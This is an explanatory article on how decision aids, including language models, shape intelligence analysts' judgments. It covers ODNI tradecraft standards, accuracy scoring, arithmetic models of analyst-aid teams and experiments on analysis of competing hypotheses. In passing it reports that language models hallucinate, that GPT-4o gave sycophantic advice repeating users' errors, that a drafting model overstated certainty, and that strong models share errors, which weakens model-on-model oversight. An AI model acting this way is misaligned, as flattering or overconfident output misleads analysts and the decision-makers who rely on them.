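# How AI decision aids affect the judgment of intelligence analysts

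## What intelligence analysts produce and where decision aids enter

Intelligence analysts draw conclusions from the information that a government's agencies collect, usually about the capabilities and intentions of foreign states and armed groups. They write for decision-makers such as ministers, generals and presidents. The evidence is nearly always incomplete, parts of it conflict, and an adversary may have planted some of it. Agencies have long given analysts decision aids. A decision aid is any procedure or tool that helps an analyst reach a conclusion, from a paper checklist to an AI system that drafts key judgments. It is hard to establish whether these aids make conclusions more accurate or distort them, because so few conclusions are ever clearly proved right or wrong.

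### From a question to a finished assessment

An all-source analyst works from every type of reporting an agency can get, including satellite images, intercepted calls, reports from human sources, diplomatic cables, and the foreign press. Specialists in one type, such as image interpreters, pass their findings to the all-source analyst, who must combine them into a single account.

In an invented case, a defence minister asks whether a neighbouring state's army, which has begun to mass near the border, will attack within sixty days. The analyst first defines what would count as an attack, then collects the available evidence. Satellite images show fuel depots and a field hospital. In an intercepted call, a colonel complains that the high command has cancelled all leave. A human source with a friend in the president's office says the president only wants to frighten the minister's government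 into a trade concession. The local papers call the build-up a yearly exercise.

The army may be exercising, bluffing or preparing to invade, and much of the evidence fits more than one of these. The analyst weighs how far to trust each item and considers what information is missing. She then writes that an attack within sixty days is unlikely, but that blood supplies moving towards the front would change that view. Colleagues comment on the draft, and a manager approves it or sends it back. Once approved, it goes to the minister as a page or two.

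People make predictable errors when they weigh evidence. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) applied psychologists' findings about judgment from incomplete and ambiguous information to the work of CIA analysts. In the book's foreword, Douglas MacEachin, who had run the agency's analytic directorate, wrote that analysts too often fit new information into the model they already hold when they should use it to question the model. He thought expertise did not prevent this error, and that the confidence that comes with expertise could make it worse. An analyst who has watched ten harmless exercises may well see the fuel depots as part of an eleventh. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, which means seeking or interpreting evidence so that it supports what one already believes.

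### Why accuracy is hard to check

If the sixty days pass and the army goes home, the assessment will look correct even if the president had meant to attack and lost his nerve, which only a few people in his office would know. Many intelligence questions concern intentions or hidden programmes, and outsiders may learn the answer very late or never. MacEachin was able to re-examine Cold War cases using Soviet and Warsaw Pact archives, but long after anyone could have applied the lesson to those cases.

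A warning can also change the outcome it predicts, which makes its accuracy harder to judge. If the analyst had said an attack was likely, the minister might have reinforced the border and protested in public, and the president might then have called off the operation. The forecast would look like a false alarm even though it had helped prevent the attack.

One outcome, even a clear one, rarely shows whether an analyst's judgment was sound. If an army attacks after an analyst put the chance at 30%, the analyst was not necessarily wrong, because events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. Distinguishing good judgment from luck requires a series of forecasts worded precisely enough to score.

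Agencies therefore tend to grade the reasoning and the writing. In his introduction to Heuer's book, the CIA veteran Jack Davis writes that MacEachin spent his weekends in the mid-1990s reading papers that the directorate had already published. MacEachin found that about a third of those meant to help policymakers contained no discernible argument for their judgments, and another third argued badly. He was assessing the arguments, though, and a paper's judgments can be right or wrong however well it argues for them.

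### The standards of Directive 203

The American rules grew out of a failure, the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. As McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, recounts, Congress responded in 2004 by making the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, answerable for the quality of analysis. ODNI issued its standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and replaced that text in 2015. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations and timely, must draw on all available sources, and must meet nine tradecraft standards:

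1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments.
3. Keep reported information apart from assumptions and judgments.
4. Assess plausible alternative hypotheses.
5. Address what matters to the customer, including implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically, and acknowledge contrary information.
7. Explain how a judgment continues or changes earlier ones.
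8. Make the most accurate judgment the information allows, and do not dodge hard calls.
9. Use visual material where it helps.

Only the eighth of ODNI's nine analytic tradecraft standards concerns accuracy, and even there ODNI asks for the best judgment the available information allows, stated clearly enough to check later. A reviewer can grade work against the other eight without knowing how events turned out.

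ODNI backs the standards by evaluating hundreds of finished products from all the agencies, running a confidential yearly survey of thousands of analysts and managers, and interviewing hundreds of senior customers a year, according to the official website of the U.S. Intelligence Community. None of these checks, as described there, compares forecasts with outcomes. Van Gelder (2019) asked whether the scale that ODNI's raters use is reliable, meaning that different raters would give a product the same grade, and whether it is valid, meaning that the grade tracks quality. Unless it is both, a higher score is weak evidence of better analysis. Some analysts also may not know the standards, since the DoD Office of Inspector General (2023) found that new analysts at four military organisations, including Cyber Command and the Office of Naval Intelligence, received no training in them during the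 COVID-19 pandemic.

For probabilities, ODNI lets analysts choose between two sets of terms and strongly discourages mixing them.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
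| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Probability describes how likely an event is, while confidence reflects how much evidence the analyst has, how good it is, and how well the analyst understands the subject. The two can vary independently. Someone who has examined a fair coin can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. The analyst in the invented case might call an attack unlikely with low confidence, because most of the judgment depends on one source's friend. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since a reader who sees "high confidence" next to "unlikely" may blend them.

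It is unclear how often analysts use the scale as written. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former analyst who says he wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it. He says analysts wrote "likely" and "unlikely" freely, without consulting the directive's framework. He would cut the seven bands to four because, he argues, nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. That objection fits only the two outermost bands, as "likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 points. His recollection is still a useful caution, because an analyst who chose a word without consulting the table may not have meant the range the table gives for it.

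ODNI does not appear to have revised the directive in 2025 or 2026. The intelligence community's website lists June 2023 as the latest revision. The Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, has no newer version either, but this is weak evidence because the list also lacks the 2022 and 2023 amendments. Those technical amendments made the ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicisation, more independent, and they required yearly training.

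In December 2025 the U.S. Congress, in its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, ordered stand-alone training in the standards and yearly surveys of analytic objectivity, but did not change the directive's text. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported in May 2026, would go further and write the standards into law. The committee confirmed that aim in August in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill would require a section on tradecraft in all-source products of 300 words or more, except those for the President's Daily Brief. The section would cover sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes from earlier judgments, but would not have to cover argument or accuracy. Agency heads would also have to develop measures of adherence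 to the standards and use them to evaluate individuals. The committee kept most of the directive's wording but dropped the instruction not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, which is odd in a bill that would have managers grade analysts. The House committee passed its own version of the yearly bill in July, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

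### Four families of aid

Decision aids enter at different points between the minister's question and the finished page. The oldest are structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), to which Heuer gave a chapter. The analyst scores each item of evidence against every hypothesis in a matrix and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In the border case, the analyst would discard the cancelled leave because it fits an exercise, a bluff and an invasion alike. Such techniques change the order in which the analyst considers the existing evidence, without supplying new facts or an answer.

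Search and summarising tools act earlier, by affecting which information reaches the analyst. Their errors can be hard to spot. McMahon imagines a surveillance team reporting that an espionage suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over at the roadside. If a tool condenses this to "the subject drove evasively", it replaces the observations with an interpretation. The third tradecraft standard requires analysts to separate the two, but an analyst who reads only the summary cannot do so.

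Classifiers flag or identify items. For example, they mark a shape in an image as a missile launcher, match a face to a name, or rank a tip as urgent. Their output is short, often a label with a score, and in principle someone can check whether it was right.

The newest aids are language models, AI systems that produce text. Analysts can also use them for searching and summarising, but their distinctive use is to draft a judgment, propose alternative hypotheses or argue against the analyst's view. A language model can also hallucinate, or present a false statement as fact. The families of aids overlap, and one system may both search for material and help write the analysis. These uses differ in how much of the conclusion the system supplies. As McMahon notes, Directive 203 has no explicit rule about any of this technology, although the word "methodologies" in the first standard is broad enough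 to cover it.

Some effects may come from the working environment as a whole. In the essay *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He says this pressure rarely causes immediate errors. If he is right, studies that count mistakes on single tasks will miss it.

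### Terms for reliance and accuracy

Automation bias is relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the analyst acts on wrong advice. For example, a classifier labels a row of fuel trucks as missile launchers, and the analyst reports launchers to the minister. In an error of omission, the analyst misses something because the aid did not flag it, such as a field hospital in an image that nobody checked again.

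The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. Agencies want appropriate reliance, which means following an aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. How often analysts accept an aid's advice is a poor measure of this. If a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100 and an analyst accepts its output in 90, the two rates match, but the ten outputs the analyst rejected may all have been correct, in which case the analyst accepted all ten of the tool's errors.

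Two measures of accuracy recur in the research. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so that of a hundred events to which a well-calibrated analyst gives 70%, about seventy occur. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

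Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the analyst gave to event i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose two analysts forecast the same four events, and only the first two happen. Analyst A gives each event a 50% chance. Each gap between forecast and outcome is 0.5, which squares to 0.25, so A's Brier score is 0.25. A is perfectly calibrated, because half the events happened, but has told the minister nothing about which ones to prepare for. Analyst B gives the first two events 80% and the others 20%. Each gap is 0.2, which squares to 0.04, so B's score is 0.04. Squaring increases the penalty for confident mistakes. If the second event had not happened, B's gap for it would have been 0.8, which squares to 0.64, and B's average across the four events would have been 0.19.

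This scoring needs a single number for each forecast, but the directive defines its terms as ranges. If an analyst writes "likely" and the event happens, the squared gap is 0.04 when the scorer takes the word to mean 80%, and about 0.20 when the scorer takes it to mean 55%.

### Kinds of evidence

Studies of decision aids differ mainly in whether anyone knows the right answer and in how closely the task resembles real analysis. Theory can explain how an aid might change a conclusion, but not how often it does. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose a problem they can score and give the aid to only some of the participants, so they can attribute a difference to the aid. These experiments are usually less realistic, because the participants may be students working for an hour and no foreign service is trying to deceive them. Tests of a language model on its own measure the quality of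 its output, but not what an analyst would do with it. Deployments and surveys involve working analysts, but outsiders seldom learn whether the resulting assessments were right, and a survey records what people believe about their tools. Investigators who write case reports usually know the outcome and may have the documents, but they mostly study failures and cannot rerun events without the aid to see whether the analysts would have done better.

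## How an aid can change an analyst's conclusion

A decision aid can affect an assessment when the analyst frames the question, chooses what to read, weighs the evidence, states a probability or writes the draft. A single system may now affect several of these steps. The trade publication GovExec (2026) reported that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has described AI tools that will sort incoming material, flag trends, help draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. An early distortion is usually harder to find than a late one because all the analyst's later work builds on it.

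### From the question to the draft

In the border case, a language model could suggest variants of the minister's question that the analyst had not considered, such as whether seizing one border post would count, or what the president would accept instead of war. It could also narrow the inquiry. Suggested prompts, autocomplete and recommended follow-up questions structure a conversation, and people tend to take the path of least effort, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *How the Effects of AI Systems Compound in People and Society*. If every suggested follow-up concerns troop numbers, the analyst may study what the army can do and never look at the trade talks, where evidence of a bluff would be. The finished paper could then omit that evidence even if every sentence in it were accurate.

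A search tool might find an image of a field hospital among thousands that nobody had time to open. But the analyst never sees what the tool ranks low, so its failures are mostly errors of omission. A tool that ranks reports by their similarity to ones the analyst has opened would send more reporting about exercises to an analyst who already believes a military exercise is under way. Three summaries may all derive from one intercepted call but look like three separate pieces of evidence.

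When the analyst weighs that evidence, an aid can assess each item against each hypothesis and record the result. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed rarely accompany the finished document, and that AI tools make it practical to record them. With such a record, a reviewer could see that the whole judgment depends on one source's friend. But a language model can also write a fluent case for whichever hypothesis the analyst already prefers, and a log of that case would not show that she reached her conclusion before the model wrote the argument.

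When people estimate a probability, they tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, which is called anchoring. Researchers measure it by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimating tumour cell percentages had an average weight of 0.51, and anchoring grew stronger under time pressure. An analyst who privately put the chance of attack at 30%, saw 60% from an aid and moved by the same proportion would end at about 45%, on the line between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance". That move is sensible if the aid is about as accurate as she is and has evidence she lacks, but she has much less reason to move if it used only the reports she already has.

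Drafting tools can catch errors of form, such as a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, without any information about whether the judgment is right. But the prose they write can overstate what is known. Kenneth Malphurs, a member of the CIA's Senior Analytic Service, used an AI model to help write an essay for Studies in Intelligence (2026), the agency's professional journal. He found that it made everything sound slightly more complete than it was, and that it tended to produce authoritative statements rather than expressions of uncertainty. This is one writer's experience with one essay, but in an assessment the same tendency could turn "a source's friend says the president wants a trade concession" into "the president wants a trade concession".

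### A model of one yes-or-no question

Simple arithmetic shows how much an aid can add when the question and the evidence are already fixed. Suppose that an analyst working alone answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and that an aid does so 85% of the time. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so that the analyst is no more likely to be wrong when the aid is wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives four cases:

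- both are right: 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5%
- only the analyst is right: 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%
- only the aid is right: 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5%
- both are wrong: 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%

The analyst forms an answer, looks at the aid's, and then decides. If the two match, she keeps her answer. With only two possible answers, that includes every case in which both are wrong. The aid can therefore change the result only in the 36% of cases where the answers differ. Let *a* be the chance that she switches when the aid disagrees and is right, and *b* the chance that she switches when it disagrees and is wrong. Then:

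Team accuracy = 0.595 + 0.105(1 − b) + 0.255a

Reliance research uses the same two quantities. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls *a* relative AI-reliance and 1 − *b* relative self-reliance. It also notes that cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice don't show whether the person relied on it.

An analyst who never switches is right 70% of the time, while one who always switches matches the aid's 85%. If she switches at random half the time, the team scores 77.5%, better than she does alone but worse than the aid alone. With perfect discrimination (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), the team reaches 95.5%, and the only errors left are those that she and the aid both make.

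Review improves on the aid alone only when the analyst corrects more of the aid's errors than she introduces. This happens when 0.105(1 − b) is greater than 0.255(1 − a), where 1 − b is the share of the aid's catchable errors that she catches and 1 − a is the share of its correct corrections that she rejects. If she catches all the catchable errors, review helps as long as she rejects less than about 41% of the correct corrections. If she catches half, the limit is about 21%.

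A more accurate aid gives the analyst far fewer chances to improve on it. When the aid is right 95% of the time, she is right and it is wrong in only 3.5% of cases, while it is right and she is wrong in 28.5%. Even if she catches every error in that 3.5%, her review beats the aid alone only if she rejects fewer than about 12% of its valid corrections to her answers. If she catches half, the limit is about 6%. Choosing at random between the two answers when they disagree gives 82.5% accuracy, 12.5 points lower than the aid alone.

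*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an AI model's response. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers paired with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the stronger of two models, reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. These workers followed GPT-4o in about 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule that weighed each worker's stated confidence against the model's record on the question followed it in 92% and would have raised their accuracy to 87.7%.

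With the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the team and the AI alone did about equally well, and the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers gained from reading the model's specific answer and judging its reasoning, which the rule could not do. So a reviewer's value depends on whether the output gives her something to check. An analyst who receives only a label and a score has less to check than one who can trace the argument back to the reports. However, the workers were answering exam questions and could sometimes verify an answer by working through the problem, which an analyst can seldom do when judging a president's intentions.

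### When the analyst and the aid make the same mistakes

Assuming independent errors is optimistic for intelligence work, because the analyst and the aid may draw on the same reporting, including anything an adversary planted in it. Suppose the analyst is still right 70% of the time and the aid 85%, but both are wrong in 12% of cases instead of 4.5%. That also changes how often both are right, only the analyst is right, and only the aid is right. The table compares this version with the two earlier ones.

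| | Aid right 85%, independent errors | Aid right 95%, independent errors | Aid right 85%, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59.5% | 66.5% | 67% |
| Only the analyst right | 10.5% | 3.5% | 3% |
| Only the aid right | 25.5% | 28.5% | 18% |
| Both wrong | 4.5% | 1.5% | 12% |
| Accuracy with full deference | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy when switching at random half the time | 77.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
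| Accuracy with perfect discrimination | 95.5% | 98.5% | 88% |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 7% | 2% | 15% |

Perfect discrimination now yields only 88% accuracy, three percentage points more than simple deference. Agreement rises from 64% of cases to 79%, and the shared answer is wrong 15% of the time, up from 7%. The aid is right in about 85% of the cases where the analyst agrees with it and about 86% of those where she does not, so agreement no longer gives her a reason to feel reassured.

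*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake as correlation neglect, in which a person treats agreement between sources as independent corroboration and so counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the analyst and the aid each start from even odds, use the same reports, and arrive at a 70% chance of attack, or odds of 7 to 3. If the analyst treated the two estimates as independent, she would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or about 84%. Her assessment would move from "likely" to "very likely" without any new evidence.

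Double counting usually does less harm to a plain yes-or-no answer. Kong and colleagues describe the evidence as a set of cues and let λ be the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. They write τ for how informative each party's cues are, and β for the person's trust in the AI, with 1 meaning no discount. For a person who ignores the overlap entirely, AI advice lowers accuracy when λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI's τ is below this threshold:

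τ(AI) < [(β + 2λ − 2) / β] × τ(person)

With full trust and 90% overlap, an aid reduces an analyst's accuracy if its τ is below 0.8 of her own. For an analyst who is right 70% of the time, that threshold is an aid accuracy of about 68%, and even the most harmful aid below it would reduce her accuracy by less than one percentage point. The aid mainly damages the stated probability and the confidence behind it, which readers of an assessment use to decide how much to prepare.

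Kong and colleagues estimated that overlap in the exam data was low, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and ruled out that workers ignored the overlap completely. Overlap was higher in mathematics, at about 20%, where people and models probably rely on the same methods. An analyst and an agency tool working from the same classified reports would probably overlap more than that, though nobody seems to have measured it.

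Seeing the aid's answer first can lead an analyst to share its errors, even where the two would otherwise have erred separately. If she reads "annual exercise" before she opens the satellite images, she is likely to interpret the fuel depots as exercise stores. She then never forms the doubt she would have had on her own, so she has no disagreement to resolve. In the extreme case, she adopts whatever the aid reports, so the two always agree, they are wrong together 15% of the time, and her review adds nothing. People who agree with an AI's conclusion may also examine its reasoning less closely, according to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

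Analysts need not always make their own judgment before seeing the aid's. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) points out that committing to a private assessment can preserve a separate signal, but early advice can supply knowledge the person lacks. An analyst who is right 70% of the time would become more accurate by copying an aid that is right 85% of the time, but she would lose the chance to catch its mistakes. The final record may not show whether she copied an error from the aid or made the same one independently. An agency can tell only if it records her first judgment and when she saw the aid's.

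Writing down an answer first also gives little protection if the analyst then shows it to the aid. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the problem with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. For each additional wrong item in a participant's first ranking, the model's advice contained about 0.26 more wrong items on average. The more of a participant's errors the advice repeated, the worse the final ranking was. Training participants to remove their own assumptions from prompts and to ask for criticism made the model less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the participant had, but did not reduce the overall carryover of errors. The researchers did not assign the first rankings, so some of the link between participants' errors and the model's may come from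 weaker participants asking weaker questions. Still, an analyst who asks a language model to check a draft cannot assume that its agreement is independent of the draft.

A second language model may not be a reliable check on the first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors, beyond the similarity expected by chance given their accuracy. If this still holds for newer systems, agreement between two strong models about the border may be little more evidence than one model's answer.

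### What the model leaves out

The border question has at least three possible answers, and the minister needs a probability for each. The analyst and the aid can therefore disagree and both be wrong, in which case even a perfect choice between their two answers would be wrong. The model also gives all errors equal weight, although missing an invasion does far more harm than a false alarm. If ten build-ups were exercises and an eleventh led to an invasion, a tool that labelled all of them exercises would be 91% accurate despite missing the invasion.

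The model also assumes that the analyst already has an answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same assumption explicitly, partly because a prior human prediction lets researchers calculate how good the best combination of human and AI predictions could be. When a language model drafts the judgment before the analyst has formed one, neither *a* nor *b* has a clear meaning. Even where they do, an agency that seldom learns whether its assessments were right cannot easily estimate them.

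The arithmetic assumes that both accuracy rates stay fixed, but the analyst's may fall if she gets less practice or rise if she learns from the aid. Analysts across an agency who use the same tool can also start making the same errors. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) tested different amounts of AI help in an experiment on cancer diagnosis. People who had reduced assistance during training became individually more accurate than a control group without AI, but when the researchers combined each group's verdicts, the assisted group lost slightly more accuracy to shared errors. Another group, which had help on its first fifteen cases and then worked alone, lost the least. So a shared tool does not necessarily make colleagues' mistakes more alike, but an agency that measures only individual accuracy would not notice if it did.

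### Practitioners' arguments about reasoning

In three essays from 2026, practitioners write mostly about what happens before an analyst has an answer to accept or reject. The essays contain arguments but no measurements.

Debora Pfaff, who teaches research at National Intelligence University, argues in Studies in Intelligence that earlier technology mainly gave analysts more data faster, while people still did the reasoning. Generative AI proposes hypotheses, makes abstractions and constructs narratives, and so becomes what she calls a "co-author of analytic reasoning". It shapes how analysts frame a problem and which options they see, much as a colleague would, but it can do so repeatedly and with a consistency, memory and scale that no colleague has. She expects analysts to give too much weight to authoritative-sounding prose and to drift towards mainstream interpretations, and junior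 analysts to learn less as they have fewer exchanges with mentors.

In the model, drift towards common interpretations means more shared errors, and weaker mentoring means lower accuracy for an analyst working alone. Researchers could test both effects. The claim that an aid is a "co-author" is harder to test, because a good colleague or a paper checklist also affects which options an analyst sees. Pfaff's argument is strongest when the aid's influence is hard to trace, for example when an analyst can no longer say which hypotheses were hers.

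Edmondson describes platforms that reward speed and legibility as creating a structural pressure that no one intends. His reference to selection effects suggests that a platform can change an agency's output without changing any analyst's mind. If clear, quick papers get more readers, and their writers get more of the important work, hesitant papers will become rarer even when the hesitation was right. The pathology experiment supports one small part of this argument, because it found that people rely more on a system's estimate when they are short of time, but its participants were not competing for readers.

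*AI and Expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as work in which decision-makers delegate their senses and their sense-making. A policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations, so others observe and interpret on the policymaker's behalf. An analyst who has a language model summarise the intercepts and draft the judgment delegates part of that task again, which raises a problem of accountability. The policymaker can question the analyst about the conclusion, but the analyst may be unable to explain a step she did not take.

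Pfaff also states flatly that AI cannot think. As evidence, she writes that a language model asked whether it can reason will generate the answer that it can produce patterns but not new knowledge. This is poor evidence, because a model generates descriptions of itself the same way it generates other text, and they need not be accurate. Whether AI "thinks" also depends partly on the meaning of the word. In the same issue, Malphurs discusses a 1960 article by Joseph Becker, who wrote that the computer does not think but follows predetermined operations. Malphurs observes that Becker's sentence, written as a description, has since become a contested argument.

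The claim about new knowledge was already false when Pfaff wrote. In December 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch in a *Nature* paper. In this system, a language model wrote short programs, a separate evaluator ran and scored them, and the best ones went back to the model to improve. The model relied on the evaluator to discard its many bad proposals, but the system found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any mathematicians had known. A cap set is a collection of grid points with no three in a line.

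Pfaff's argument about influence does not need the premise, and is arguably stronger without it. If an aid can find an answer that experts missed, an analyst who dismisses its hypotheses as mere patterns will sometimes reject the right one. But while a computer could check every cap set that FunSearch proposed, an analyst has no comparable way to find out whether an original and persuasive theory about the president's intentions is true.

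## Experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer designed ACH to help analysts systematically compare a theory they cannot verify, such as one about a president's intentions, with its rivals. He wanted to counter confirmation bias, especially the habit of picking the explanation that looks most likely and stopping once the reporting seems to support it. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the technique a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Later experiments mostly failed to find the benefit, although they tested some parts of the procedure much better than others.

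### The eight steps

Heuer asks the analyst to work through these steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark how well it fits each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
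5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items that could be wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the less likely ones.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion needs to change.

Step 3 departs most from analysts' habits. Left to themselves, analysts may pick a favourite hypothesis and go through the evidence for it. Working across each row of the matrix instead shows whether an item of evidence is diagnostic, meaning more likely under one hypothesis than another.

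Step 5 draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, object that Popper's argument concerned universal claims. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but a single report could almost never refute "the army is preparing to invade".

Heuer marked his matrix with pluses and minuses, and he warned that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. Later versions use numerical scores. In one common version, the analyst rates each item from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to +2 (highly consistent), then adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis whose total is closest to zero ranks first. Software from the Palo Alto Research Center also adjusts each score for how credible and how relevant the analyst judges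 the item to be.

### When counting gives the wrong answer

Suppose the analyst in the border case has only two hypotheses, an exercise and an invasion, and initially considers them equally likely. She has three items of evidence, which are independent of each other given either hypothesis. The probabilities are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if it is an exercise | Probability if it is an invasion | Counts against |
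|---|---|---|---|
| New fuel depots | 0.4 | 0.6 | Exercise, weakly |
| Field hospital | 0.4 | 0.6 | Exercise, weakly |
| Invitation to foreign observers | 0.9 | 0.1 | Invasion, strongly |

Two items count against an exercise and one against an invasion, so a plain count favours invasion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by how much better each item fits one hypothesis than the other:

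Odds of exercise to invasion = 1 × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.9/0.1) = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% probability that the army is exercising. The plain count favors the other hypothesis because it gives weak evidence the same weight as evidence that nearly rules out a hypothesis.

The scale from −2 to +2 only partly fixes this. If the analyst scores the two weak items −1 each and the strong one −2, the two hypotheses tie at −2. A third weak item, with the same probabilities as the first two, would put the exercise at −3 and leave the invasion at −2. The matrix would then favour invasion, although Bayes' rule would still give the exercise a probability of about 73%.

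The matrix also has no set place for the base rate, which is how often each kind of event happens in general. If nine out of ten such build-ups had been exercises, the starting odds would be 9 to 1, and the original three items would raise them to 36 to 1, or about 97%. An analyst could add the record of past build-ups as another row, but Heuer's procedure does not include this step.

Discarding the positive ratings loses information too. Mandel and colleagues give the example of one hypothesis with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second ranks first even though almost nothing supports it. The result can also depend on how readily an analyst uses the extreme ratings. In another of their examples, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against B. A gets −5 from all of them. B gets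 −6 from an analyst who uses −2 freely, −5 from a second and −3 from one who reserves −2 for rare cases. The first analyst's matrix therefore favours A, the second's is tied and the third's favours B. (The paper prints the first and third results the other way round, but the instability is the same.)

### Tests of confirmation bias

These examples show that the scoring rule can fail, but they do not show that analysts would do better without the technique. People also count evidence badly on their own, and Heuer mainly wanted to stop analysts favouring a hypothesis they already held.

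In an early test in 2000, Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). Tests aimed at confirmation bias were less encouraging. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) criticised most earlier research for using abstract puzzles with only a few items of evidence. They built a longer task around the explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, in which participants first saw evidence that favoured one explanation and later saw evidence for a rival.

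Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, report that in the version of the experiment published in 2008, ACH reduced bias among participants with no analytic experience but not among experienced ones, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with. ACH also did not seem to make participants more willing to abandon one hypothesis for another. The experiment had only 24 participants across four conditions, so it could easily have missed a real effect or found a false one.

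Convertino, Pirolli and colleagues tested a shared software version of ACH in 2008 with nine groups of three students. Bias persisted in every group and was stronger where the members had started with similar beliefs. All nine groups used ACH, so the experiment could not show whether the software helped. The results suggest that including people with different views in a group may matter more than giving the group a shared matrix.

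Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. She adapted her scenario from the false reporting on Iraq's biological weapons before the 2003 invasion. ACH made no significant difference to how many participants showed confirmation bias, or to how many gave extra weight to evidence because of its place in the sequence. The possibility that someone was lying had the most effect on how credible participants found an item of evidence. Analysts using ACH are supposed to consider this possibility, but the method doesn't include a way to judge it.

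Whitesmith's small sample consisted of seven British intelligence staff and 39 university staff and students, according to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024). She calculated that a test of that size had about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Her result is therefore evidence against a large benefit, but the test could easily have missed a modest one.

Maegherman and colleagues tested a larger sample of 191 law students, who read about a criminal suspect and chose what further evidence to collect. One group learned ACH and the other received only information about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and their ratings of his guilt did not differ. The students showed little confirmation bias for ACH to reduce, and only about a third of those who learned ACH said they had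 used the matrix.

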